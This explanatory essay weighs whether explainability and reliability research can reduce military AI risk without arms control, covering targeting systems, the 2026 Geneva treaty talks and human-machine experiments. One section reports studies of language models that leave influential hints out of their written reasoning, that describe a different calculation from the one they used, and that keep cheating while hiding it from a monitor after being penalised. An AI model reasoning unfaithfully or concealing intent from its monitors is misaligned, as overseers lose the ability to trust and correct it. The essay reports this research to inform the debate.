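# Whether technical safety and explainability research can reduce military AI risk without arms control

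## Military AI, its risks, and two ways to reduce them

Military AI is software that armed forces use for work once thought to need human judgement, such as recognising a vehicle in a photograph, ranking possible targets or steering a drone. A few specialised weapons have had some of these abilities for decades. Since about 2017, progress in machine learning has extended them to intelligence analysis, planning and targeting. Machine learning systems pick up patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Errors in military AI can kill people, and its speed may change how states behave in a crisis. There are broadly two ways to reduce these risks. Engineers can make the systems easier to understand, more dependable and better suited to the people who use them. States can agree to limit what they build and use. Researchers and governments disagree about how much engineering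 can reduce the risks without such agreements. This disagreement matters in practice because in November 2026 states again put off a decision on binding rules for autonomous weapons.

### Two uses of military AI

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action, leaving the decision to a person. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the US military. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, marks objects that its image-recognition models classify as possible targets, and helps staff match each target with an available weapon. An officer still approves the strike. Such systems appeal to armed forces because they speed up this work. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported in 2024 that an American army corps using Maven could do targeting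 work with about 20 people that had taken about 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. Armed forces have also used AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Israel's Harpy, a flying munition that dates from around 1990, meets this definition without using modern machine learning. Its crew launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. The Harpy circles while its receiver scans for radar signals that match a stored list, then dives on the source and explodes. People choose the area and the type of target, but not the particular radar.

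The distinction between decision support and autonomy is less clear in practice than on paper. An officer who has twenty seconds to approve each recommendation formally makes the decision but may contribute nothing to it. A pilot may fly a drone by hand for most of its journey and leave the last few hundred metres to software. Fighters have already used such semi-autonomous, AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026). Drones that choose and strike targets entirely by themselves are rarer. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that such drones have been used in a few conflict zones but not widely so far.

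### Accidents, misuse and structural risk

In the 2019 essay *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe divided the dangers of AI into accidents, misuse and structural risk. This division suits military AI because each kind of danger has different victims and needs a different remedy.

An accident is an unintended harm that happens because a system behaves in a way its designers or users did not expect. For example, an image classifier that learned mostly from desert scenes might label a tractor in a snowy field as a missile launcher. The victims are usually civilians near the supposed target or soldiers on the system's own side. Most engineering work on military AI addresses this danger, and campaigners for a treaty also stress it. According to The Straits Times, they object that autonomous weapons can behave unpredictably and so make fatal errors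 more likely.

Misuse is harm that someone intends or knowingly accepts when using a system that works. For example, a government might send armed drones against an ethnic minority, or a commander might loosen the settings of a targeting program so that it proposes strikes that will kill many bystanders. Better engineering can make misuse worse, since a drone that recognises faces more reliably is also more useful to an assassin.

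Structural risk is danger that arises from how a technology changes states' incentives and interactions, even when no system malfunctions. Suppose one state becomes able to find and destroy its rival's missile launchers within minutes. In a crisis, the rival then has a reason to fire early or to hand the launch decision to software that can react in time. The first state can see this, so it has a reason to strike even sooner. Both states are responding sensibly to each other, and every machine works correctly. If war follows, it harms soldiers and civilians on both sides and quite possibly people in countries that took no part.

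Zwetsloot and Dafoe added structural risk to the more familiar categories of accident and misuse because they thought those two focus attention and remedies on the last step in a causal chain, which is the system that failed or the person who abused it. The categories overlap. A false alarm from a sensor is an accident, but if the alarm starts a war, part of the reason may be that both sides had left themselves no time to check it.

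### What engineers and diplomats try to change

Much of the technical research concerns explainability, the degree to which people can get a true and usable account of why an AI system produced an output. A full list of the numbers inside a neural network is accurate, but a commander could not use it to understand the output. A system can also give a justification that is easy to understand but has little to do with how it computed its answer.

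Reliability is the probability that a system performs as intended under stated conditions. A score of 95 per cent in clear-weather trials is therefore weak evidence of how the system will perform in smoke, under radio jamming, or against an enemy who has learned to disguise trucks.

Human-machine teaming is the division of a task between people and AI systems, including how people check, accept or reject machine advice. Automation bias is relying on that advice more than its accuracy warrants, and algorithm aversion is rejecting it more than its accuracy warrants. If 90 of a program's 100 target identifications are correct, an officer who approves them all lets ten errors through. An officer who rejects them all loses 90 correct identifications and may fall back on a slower or less accurate method. A military wants officers to catch most of the errors and keep most of the correct identifications.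 Training that only makes officers more trusting or more suspicious reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other.

Diplomatic remedies include arms control, which consists of agreements between states that limit the development, testing, production, deployment or use of weapons. They also include confidence-building measures, such as notifications, hotlines and shared information, which lower the risk of misunderstanding without limiting weapons. Verification is the collection and assessment of evidence on whether a state is keeping an agreement. It is unusually hard for AI because two physically identical drones may carry different software, one version waiting for an operator's approval and the other not, and a state could swap the versions with an overnight update. Diplomats therefore need engineers' help with verification, whether or not they see engineering as an alternative to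 treaties.

### Replace, complement or undermine

One claim is that technical research can replace arms control, at least by making new treaties unnecessary. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that well-designed weapons might one day obey the laws of war better than frightened soldiers do, though he has also favoured a pause on deployment until they can. The legal scholars Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman argued in 2013 that a ban would not work and that states should build up standards within existing law. The United States took a related position in a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, which described how autonomy in weapons could spare civilians. All of them still rely on existing international humanitarian law, and expect better technology to help armies follow it.

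Others, such as the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, hold that technical research can complement arms control and that neither is enough alone. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Türk wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, and any whose functioning and effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. Under such a rule, a weapon's legality would depend partly on its explainability and reliability. Somebody would have to measure both, and armies would have a legal reason to care about the results. The International Committee of the Red Cross similarly wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

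Technical research may undermine arms control by making weapons easier to field. An army that distrusts its autonomous drones will not use them, but it loses that reason for restraint once engineers fix them. This is an example of risk compensation, in which people respond to a safety improvement by taking greater risks. Using mathematical models of technology races, Robert Trager and colleagues have found conditions under which safety advances leave everyone in more danger, because competitors use the gain to pursue speed or power. Supporters of a ban often have a related political worry, that a government could point to well-tested, responsible AI as an excuse for refusing a treaty.

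Each of these claims can be right in different circumstances. The same improvement in reliability might encourage two rivals to deploy military AI faster if they have no binding agreement, but make an agreement easier to keep once they have one.

### What would count as lower risk

Reducing the risk from military AI means fewer accidents, fewer wrongful strikes (attacks on people or objects that the laws of war protect) or fewer crises between states. Higher test scores and greater trust among a system's users may lead to less harm, but both can also rise while harm stays the same or grows.

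The expected number of wrongful strikes is the number of strikes multiplied by the share that are wrongful, so more accurate software can still lead to more wrongful strikes if an army strikes more often. If an army carries out 1,000 strikes and 10 per cent are wrongful, that makes 100. If better software then halves the error rate to 5 per cent, but the army carries out 4,000 strikes because targeting has become quick and seems safe, the number of wrongful strikes doubles to 200. The software could reduce harm overall if the new strikes replaced unguided shelling that would have killed more people. A fair comparison therefore depends on what the army would otherwise have done, which an accuracy score does not measure.

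Trust is an even weaker sign of safer use. Officers who report more confidence in a system after seeing its explanations are safer users only if their confidence rises when the system is right and falls when it is wrong. If their confidence rises in both cases, it leads to automation bias.

Crises are the hardest to count because they are rare and each has many causes, so a decade without one proves little about any particular technology. Armed forces also tend to keep their records of accidents and mistaken strikes secret. Most of the available evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from experiments with people and software, older weapons whose history is better known, and formal models of how rivals behave. This evidence can support conclusions, but with less confidence than a count of actual accidents would.

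### Where the treaty talks stand

The main forum for negotiating limits on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with protocols on particular weapons, such as mines and blinding lasers. It has 128 member states and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. According to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years.

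A group of government experts has worked on autonomous weapons under the convention for years. Its most recent instructions, reproduced by UNODA (2025), the UN's disarmament office, were to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair in a United Nations transcript. That left the next step to the convention's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations on an agreement.

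States came to the talks disagreeing about whether new rules should be binding and how long negotiations should take. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to negotiate a binding treaty within a year. The conference chair proposed taking two years to negotiate a binding protocol. Britain, Germany and France preferred to negotiate an instrument and leave open whether it would be binding, according to a campaigner cited by The Straits Times. The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement, arguing that international law already provides a framework for warfare. Israel and Russia also opposed binding rules. The legal news service Jurist reported that Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous technologies.

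China's position is harder to classify. In a 2022 working paper, it proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. But it defined the unacceptable ones narrowly, as weapons that are lethal, allow no human intervention or recall, strike indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a ban on it would restrict China little. India voted against the UN General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023.

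Supporters of a binding treaty were clearly in the majority. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries in favour worldwide and about a dozen against. At the conference, it recorded 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

The proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 began the week with a clear majority behind it, but the conference required consensus. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account from the conference, though Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty. By Thursday evening, the text included alternatives to all the proposal's main terms, such as "consider and formulate" for "negotiate". During Friday night, the protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". A still weaker text at about 2 a.m. kept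 the word "negotiate" and a mention of "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and they were gone by 3:30 a.m.

Early on Saturday 21 November, states decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group has 2027 and 2028 to draft it, and states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. This is a small advance on the 2023 instructions, under which the experts drafted only elements of an instrument. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement" while allowing that the glass might be half empty. Løvold is more pessimistic, arguing that Russia and the United States each keep a veto over any later move to binding rules, and that states that want such rules will have to seek them outside the convention. The veto comes from the convention's procedure, and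 the new mandate does not weaken it.

The Geneva talks are also limited to weapons that select and attack targets without a person, so they exclude decision-support systems such as Maven. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, notes that policymakers have paid growing attention to the wider military use of AI since 2023, mostly at the United Nations and in a series of summits. These efforts have achieved even less than the Geneva talks. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* describes a General Assembly resolution that did little more than arrange a three-day exchange of views in 2026. The United States had voted for a similar text in 2024 but voted against this one, as did Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. It objected that the resolution might lead towards global governance of the technology. At one summit, only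 35 of the 85 states present endorsed a voluntary declaration on responsible use, and neither the United States nor China was among them, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*.

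## What explanations of AI output do for engineers and commanders

Explainability has supporters on both sides of the treaty debate. Wood (2024) points out in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that the Pentagon and the International Committee of the Red Cross both name it as a factor in responsible use. Explainability is appealing because an officer who knows why a program picked out a building has a chance of noticing that it picked the wrong one.

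Explanations help the engineers who build and repair these systems. It is much less clear that they help an officer decide whether to approve a strike, and some kinds can make that decision worse. A lot depends on where the explanation comes from and whether the officer can check it.

### Where explanations come from

Most image classifiers and language models are neural networks, which turn an input into an output through millions or billions of small calculations. They contain no written rules that an engineer could read to explain an output, so the explanation has to come from a separate procedure, which can produce a wrong explanation even when the output is right.

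Explanations of an image classifier's output usually highlight the parts of the picture that affected it. Software covers one small patch of the photograph, runs the classifier again and records how far the score drops. If the score for "missile launcher" falls from 0.90 to 0.35 when the patch hides a long tube on a vehicle's roof, the software colours the tube brightly. It leaves a patch of sky dark if hiding it changes nothing. Repeating this across the whole photograph produces a heatmap. Faster methods instead calculate how sensitive the score is to a tiny change in each pixel.

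A heatmap shows which parts of an input a network was sensitive to, but not how the network interpreted them. Wood retells an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin in which a classifier is given a photograph of a dog. The heatmap of the evidence that it is a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the heatmap of the evidence that it is a transverse flute. Some heatmaps depend little on what the network has learned. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's learned values with random numbers and found that several popular methods still produced much the same heatmaps, because they were mostly tracing the edges of objects.

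A decision-support system can also show a confidence score and the source data behind a recommendation, such as a satellite image, phone intercept or drone track. The source data is useful because an officer can check it against other intelligence, but it doesn't show how much weight the model gave each input. The screen might display three intercepts when the model relied almost entirely on a vehicle's location.

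Confidence scores can be poorly calibrated. If a system is well calibrated, about 90 per cent of the recommendations it marks "90 per cent" are correct. Chuan Guo and colleagues showed in 2017 that modern neural networks tend to be overconfident. Engineers can correct this on test data, but the correction may not hold in a new place or season. The NZ Herald describes Lavender, an Israeli program that scores, as a percentage, how likely a Palestinian is to belong to a militant group. Such a score means little to an officer unless somebody has compared past scores with the truth, which is hard to establish in a war. According to the same account, reports to senior Israeli leaders did not indicate how the military had derived its intelligence, for instance whether it came from human analysts.

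Language models can write out their reasoning step by step before answering, which looks more like a staff officer's memo. This now matters for targeting because the US military has combined Anthropic's language model Claude with the Maven system to find and rank targets in Iran and Venezuela, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Georgia Tech (2026). The written steps influence the answer because the model takes its own text as input, but the model can also use information that doesn't appear in those steps.

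In the 2025 paper *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often this happens. They gave models multiple-choice questions, then asked the same questions with a hint added, such as a note in the file's metadata giving an answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had evidently caused the switch, so a faithful explanation would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of such cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in about 39 per cent. Both models are now far behind the best available, and the rates for current ones may well differ. In military use, an analyst could tell a model that the colonel thinks a vehicle is a launcher, and the model could agree for that reason but write a sensible paragraph about wheelbases and exhaust heat that doesn't mention the colonel's opinion.

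Written reasoning is still useful to engineers if they are careful with it. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model monitoring another model for certain kinds of cheating on programming tasks caught about 95 per cent of cases when it could read the other model's reasoning, and about 60 per cent when it could see only the actions. They then penalised the monitored model whenever its reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. A military that trained a model to produce reasoning that officers found reassuring could have the same problem.

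The most direct approach is to analyse the network's internal parts. Researchers record its internal activity on many inputs and use a simpler network to break that activity into recognisable features, such as "vehicle with a long barrel". They then suppress a feature and see whether the output changes, which gives evidence of cause that a heatmap or written explanation often lacks. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used such methods in 2025 to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found that one set of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it gave a plausible description of a different calculation, carrying the one as children learn at school.

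Internal analysis also has gaps. The researchers studied a simplified stand-in for the model, which can differ from the original, and reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The work took specialists so long that an officer with a few minutes to decide could not have used it, though it may become faster.

### One recommendation, four users

Suppose a decision-support system marks the tractor in the earlier snowy-field example as a missile launcher, with 91 per cent confidence. In its training photographs, most launchers stood on pale, empty desert and most tractors in green fields. Four people might want an explanation, at different times and for different purposes.

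The developer encounters the problem months before anyone uses the system. Heatmaps for several hundred test photographs are brightest over the ground around the vehicles, which suggests that the network has learned to recognise backgrounds. The developer can check this by pasting the same tractor into a green field and running the classifier again. If the label changes, the developer adds pictures of farm vehicles in snow and retrains the network. Even an unreliable explanation is useful at this stage, because checking a wrong lead takes only an afternoon.

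The tester has to decide where the army may safely use the system. A tester who knows that backgrounds matter can collect snow scenes and measure the error rate on them separately, because an overall average would hide it. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that formal methods and simulations can assess AI systems only partially, and that the systems' opacity further limits reliable evaluation. An explanation can suggest which failures to look for but cannot show that there are no others.

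The operator has one image and perhaps a few minutes. A heatmap centred on the vehicle would look reassuring whether the vehicle was a launcher or a tractor, and one centred on the snow would be a warning only to someone who had learned to read it that way. The source data would help more. If the screen shows that the recommendation rests on a single photograph, with no radar emissions or military communications nearby, the operator can ask for a drone to take another look. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* recommends this kind of corroboration, from phone signals or human sources, unless the model's certainty is close to 100 per cent, and preferably even then.

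The investigator arrives after the strike has killed a farmer, and has weeks to work. With the original image and the exact software version, the investigator can rerun the case, swap the background as the developer might have done, and find the fault. A log of what appeared on the operator's screen helps show whether the software failed or the operator failed to heed a warning. A language model's later explanation of its recommendation is much weaker evidence, because the model writes a new account when asked. The investigation can prevent the next mistake if the army passes the findings to the developer.

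Developers, testers and investigators can treat an explanation as a hypothesis and test it, but operators usually have to accept or reject it untested.

### Wood's argument, and where it is weakest

Nathan Gabriel Wood, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, reaches a similar conclusion. Wood argues that explainability mainly helps designers and troubleshooters, and that armies risk overrating how much it helps the people who use AI in combat.

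Many autonomous weapon systems contain no AI to explain. A missile that homes in on radar signals, such as the Harpy, follows fixed criteria, and its crew needs to know when it will work rather than why. A more advanced weapon might contain an opaque neural network, but if it operates without supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation during the mission. Explanations written in advance would not help much either. The weapon could encounter targets from many angles and in different weather, so any list short enough to use would leave out cases that could matter.

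Wood argues that explanations are of limited use even in supervised systems, where a person could read them and step in, because brief ones omit the subtle factors behind a decision and full ones take too long and require a computer scientist's training. Explanations may also make commanders complacent. Commanders might assume that anyone with general training can supervise any explainable system, or treat explainability as a "check box" that makes a weapon acceptable.

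Wood would rather have soldiers work like combat dog handlers, each training with one system until its habits become familiar. Wood can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by the family dog, Buddy, and knows which ones mean Buddy has found food and needs to go on the leash. A stranger with a written guide to the six kinds would do worse, and so would an animal psychologist who understood dogs in general.

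The argument is close to irrefutable for weapons that nobody supervises. It is weaker for decision-support systems, partly because they differ from dogs in two ways. A dog doesn't change overnight, but an army can replace a model with a new version and leave its operators with habits that suit the old one. Dog handlers also find out quickly when they have misread a dog, while a targeting officer may never learn who was in a targeted building. Without that feedback, it is hard to develop a feel for the system's mistakes.

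Wood also assumes that armed forces act in good faith and set their systems cautiously, accepting missed targets to avoid wrongful strikes. RUSI's analysis doesn't assume this. It notes that a low threshold for identification could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate, and holds that both the analyst and the commander must understand how the model arrived at the target and at its level of certainty. That seems right at least for the threshold, because a commander can't sensibly choose between 70 and 90 without knowing how many wrongful deaths to expect at each setting.

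The best-known disaster in this debate supports Wood's view less clearly than it first appears. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. Wood blames overconfidence in the ship's Aegis combat system and a poor interface, and argues that opacity was not the cause. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) give nearly the opposite account in *What is Human in Judgment?*, saying that Aegis identified the aircraft correctly and the crew rejected its output under stress. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had recorded the airliner climbing while crew members reported it descending. Nobody needed to understand how the software worked, but a display that showed the captain the evidence of the climb might have helped. Showing people the evidence behind an output is one aim of explainable AI.

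### What earlier experiments found

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested the idea on a large scale between 2017 and 2021. Its explainable AI programme funded eleven teams to build systems that were easier to understand without losing accuracy, and to find out whether users could then trust and manage them appropriately. David Gunning and colleagues, who helped run the programme, summarised the results in a 2021 retrospective.

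Users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved users' performance only when the task was hard enough to make them worth reading, and the effort of reading could hinder them. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, especially in unusual cases. This counts against a strong reading of Wood, since a supervising officer's job is to catch errors. The findings about difficulty and effort support Wood, however, because combat leaves little attention to spare.

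A 2023 monograph from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff, reports a controlled experiment in which experienced professionals were more accurate at cognitive tasks when an AI agent gave them more explainable recommendations. Explanations can therefore help users as well as engineers. Yet people who considered themselves experts were reluctant to engage with the more sophisticated algorithms. Self-described non-experts were significantly more likely to accept recommendations that the agent presented differently each time, although changing the presentation does not make advice correct.

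Civilian research shows the same danger more clearly. In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether or not it was correct. The tasks included judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school admission questions. A 2022 meta-analysis by Max Schemmer and colleagues found that people did better with explainable AI than with no AI, but on average no better than people who saw only the AI's answer.

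Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld reviewed this literature in 2023 and argued that the results were disappointing because an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the person verify the answer. Anyone can follow a line drawn through a maze and see whether it hits a wall, but a heatmap over a truck looks equally convincing when the label is wrong. Their account fits the snowy field, where a list of sources gave the operator something to check and a coloured photograph did not. It also suggests that an explanation's value depends on whether the person has the time and means to verify the answer. This seems a better rule than Wood's division between engineers and soldiers, since engineers differ from soldiers here only in having more of both.

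### The "Black Box Warfare" experiments

The largest test on soldiers so far is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which the Journal of Conflict Resolution published online in July. The legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky, the cybersecurity researcher Ryan Shandler and the political scientist Michael Gross built a close replica of a decision-support system that a military uses for targeting, then ran two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

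The main comparison was between simulated decisions in which AI had produced the intelligence on a target and those in which human analysts had, according to the University of Haifa's description of its own project, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. The researchers wanted to know whether soldiers would defer more to the machine. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers. He also reports that the difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage.

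More detailed information eliminated this gap. Schneier (2026) reprints the abstract in the post *AI for Military Support*, where a reader's comment describes the added detail as three points of source data in each strike scenario. If so, the experiment tested only one kind of explanation, the display of inputs, and has little bearing on heatmaps, written reasoning or the analysis of a model's internal parts. According to the abstract, explainable features reduced algorithm aversion and encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations" of the system's recommendations.

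Shereshevsky and colleagues found no evidence of automation bias in this setting. The study is valuable because writers on the law and ethics of military AI often assume that officers will approve whatever the machine proposes without scrutiny. Shereshevsky adds that it is a single study with clear limitations. One limitation is that an officer taking part in a study has no queue of further targets and no superior demanding more strikes.

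A bigger difficulty is that the reported outcome is willingness to approve a strike, not whether the decision was correct. Diagnosing algorithm aversion requires some idea of how accurate the machine is. If participants believed that a real targeting program made more mistakes than a human analyst, their reluctance might have been good judgement. The experiment shows that soldiers treated the machine and the human analysts differently, and that source data removed the difference. It doesn't show whether they should have trusted the machine more or the analysts less.

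Experiments can measure whether AI output helps people choose correctly. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 Australian trainee officers short films in which a stranger approached friendly troops, sometimes with a weapon and sometimes with a phone or camera. Each film had a right answer under the rules of engagement. Labels imitating an AI system's output made no significant difference to whether participants chose correctly, even when the labels were wrong. The labels came without explanations, and the researchers had warned participants that some might be inaccurate. Repeating the experiment with explanations added would answer the question that "Black Box Warfare" leaves open.

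### Why more approvals do not mean less risk

Take again the officer with 100 recommendations, of which 90 are correct. Without explanations, the officer approves 60 of the correct ones and 3 of the wrong ones, which makes 63 approvals. Explanations then raise the total to 83. That increase is compatible with very different results:

| | Correct recommendations approved (of 90) | Wrong recommendations approved (of 10) | Total approved |
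|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 60 | 3 | 63 |
| Explanations that help the officer tell right from wrong | 82 | 1 | 83 |
| Explanations that only reassure | 75 | 8 | 83 |

An experiment that only counted approvals could not distinguish the last two rows, even though the officer given helpful explanations cut wrongful strikes by two thirds and the officer given reassuring ones nearly tripled them. The useful measure is the difference between the approval rates for correct and wrong recommendations. It starts at 37 percentage points, rises to 81 with the helpful explanations and falls to 3 with the reassuring ones, which means that officer is hardly checking anything.

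In a review of research on trust in AI, the psychologists Everett, Claessens and colleagues draw the same distinction, separating a system's trustworthiness from people's trust in it, and both from trusting behaviour. Approvals are trusting behaviour, and they can increase without the system becoming any more reliable. *Trusted Partners*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, criticises defence research for concentrating on features that "build trust into the system", including explainability. It describes such features as necessary but not sufficient for well-calibrated trust, and recommends more research on how people respond to them.

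Even a faithful explanation that an officer can check covers only the recommendation on the screen. *The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026) describes AI-enabled workflows that determine which options reach a commander before the commander weighs any alternatives. When aircraft are short of fuel and the software highlights one building, the officer considers only that building. The officer may learn exactly why it qualified but nothing about the buildings the software filtered out, including any that would have put fewer civilians at risk. Engineers could display the leading rejected options with the reason for each rejection, but the officer would then have more to read in the same few minutes.

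## How people and AI systems decide together

Governments that use AI to find targets often reassure critics that a person approves every strike. Approval makes strikes safer only if the reviewer rejects wrong targets more often than right ones. Experiments and past accidents suggest that people can do this when they have their own evidence, but that haste, habit and training can easily prevent it.

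### When a human check removes errors

Suppose a program proposes 1,000 targets, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. Reviewers reject 10 per cent of the right ones, out of caution or by mistake, and approve the other 810. If they also reject 30 per cent of the wrong targets, they approve the other 70, so 8.0 per cent of the 880 approved targets are wrong. If they instead reject 80 per cent of the wrong ones, they approve only 20, and the share falls to 2.4 per cent.

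| Reviewers reject | Right targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Wrong share of approved targets | Correct decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 | 100 | 10.0% | 900 |
| 10% of right, 10% of wrong | 810 | 90 | 10.0% | 820 |
| 10% of right, 30% of wrong | 810 | 70 | 8.0% | 840 |
| 10% of right, 80% of wrong | 810 | 20 | 2.4% | 890 |

A reviewer who rejects every tenth target without looking at it would produce roughly the results in the second row. This prevents ten wrongful strikes only because the army strikes less, and each remaining strike is as likely to be wrong as before. The ratio that matters is the share of wrong targets that reviewers approve divided by the share of right targets that they approve. Review multiplies the odds that a target is wrong by this ratio, which is 1 for the random reviewer, 0.78 for the weak reviewers and 0.22 for the strong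 ones. Even the strong reviewers' gain can disappear if faster software lengthens the list of targets.

Reviewers catch more errors if their mistakes differ from the machine's. If a classifier mistakes a tractor in the snow for a missile launcher, a reviewer looking at the same blurred photograph may well do the same, but one with fresh drone video has a separate chance of getting it right. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes this effect in a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses. Groups that mixed doctors and AI models did better than doctors or models alone because the two made systematically different errors, which cancelled out. A targeting officer who sees the machine's answer before forming a view judges somewhat less independently.

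Habit can also make a human check ineffective. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a radiotherapy machine, evidently the Therac-25, that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. It often stopped with a poorly explained error message, and the operator had to press P to continue. Most of the messages meant nothing, so operators got used to pressing P dozens or hundreds of times a day. When a real fault occurred, one operator restarted the machine several times and delivered an overdose each time.

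In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways make the popular proposal that operators should carefully review each AI-generated target at every stage of the targeting process. This is sensible if the stages bring in new evidence, but if they only add more approvals, operators will probably give each one less attention.

### Aircraft identification in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, used machine advice in a military task. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft with some features obscured, spending 7 or 10 seconds on each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst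 and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described the adviser as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew almost nothing about AI to distrust it, people who knew a little to trust it too much, and people who knew a lot to fall somewhere in between. The results roughly fit this prediction. Participants with the least AI background changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent for people with more background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. The last figure is uncertain because few participants had that much background. Three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index of AI background that ran to almost 0.9.

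Like the approval rates in "Black Box Warfare", these rates don't show whether people chose correctly. The fall from 25 to 16 per cent could mean that knowledgeable people resisted bad advice, or that they ignored good advice as well.

One result does measure accuracy, among people who did badly in the practice rounds. It counts only answers changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Among those with the least AI background, about half of these changes were corrections, so the advice did about as much harm as good. The share rose to nearly 70 per cent among those with the most. This is encouraging for AI education, but people who know about AI may differ from others in ways that a course would not reproduce.

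### The West Point experiment

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues ran the same test on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with, getting 77 per cent of practice rounds right compared with the civilians' 52 per cent, which is barely better than guessing between two answers.

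The published percentages are easy to misread because they use different denominators:

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice rounds | 77% | 52% |
| Changed answer after advice, in the summary tables | 14% | 23% |
| Changed answer after advice, in the text | 6.5% | 11.6% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, out of easier rounds where it was wrong (model estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
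| "Algorithm aversion", out of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The paper gives two sets of switching rates without explaining why. In both, cadets changed their answers roughly 60 per cent as often as civilians did.

The most solid finding is that cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as civilians. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice in an estimated 8.3 per cent of rounds and civilians in 18.2 per cent. The figures of 3.9 and 9.0 per cent understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they also count rounds in which the AI was right, about half of the total. All four figures come from the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

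The figures for algorithm aversion are much less convincing. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets and civilians rejected correct advice equally often, and far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But cadets received AI advice in 516 easier rounds, and it was right in about 258 of them. The paper counts 229 of those as algorithm aversion. Judging by their practice scores, cadets would already have had the right answer in most of the 258 rounds, so they had no reason to change it. The count must therefore include many rounds in which cadets agreed with the AI. The paper describes a sample limited to advice that contradicted the participant, but the totals don't match that description. How often cadets rejected correct advice that contradicted them is still unknown.

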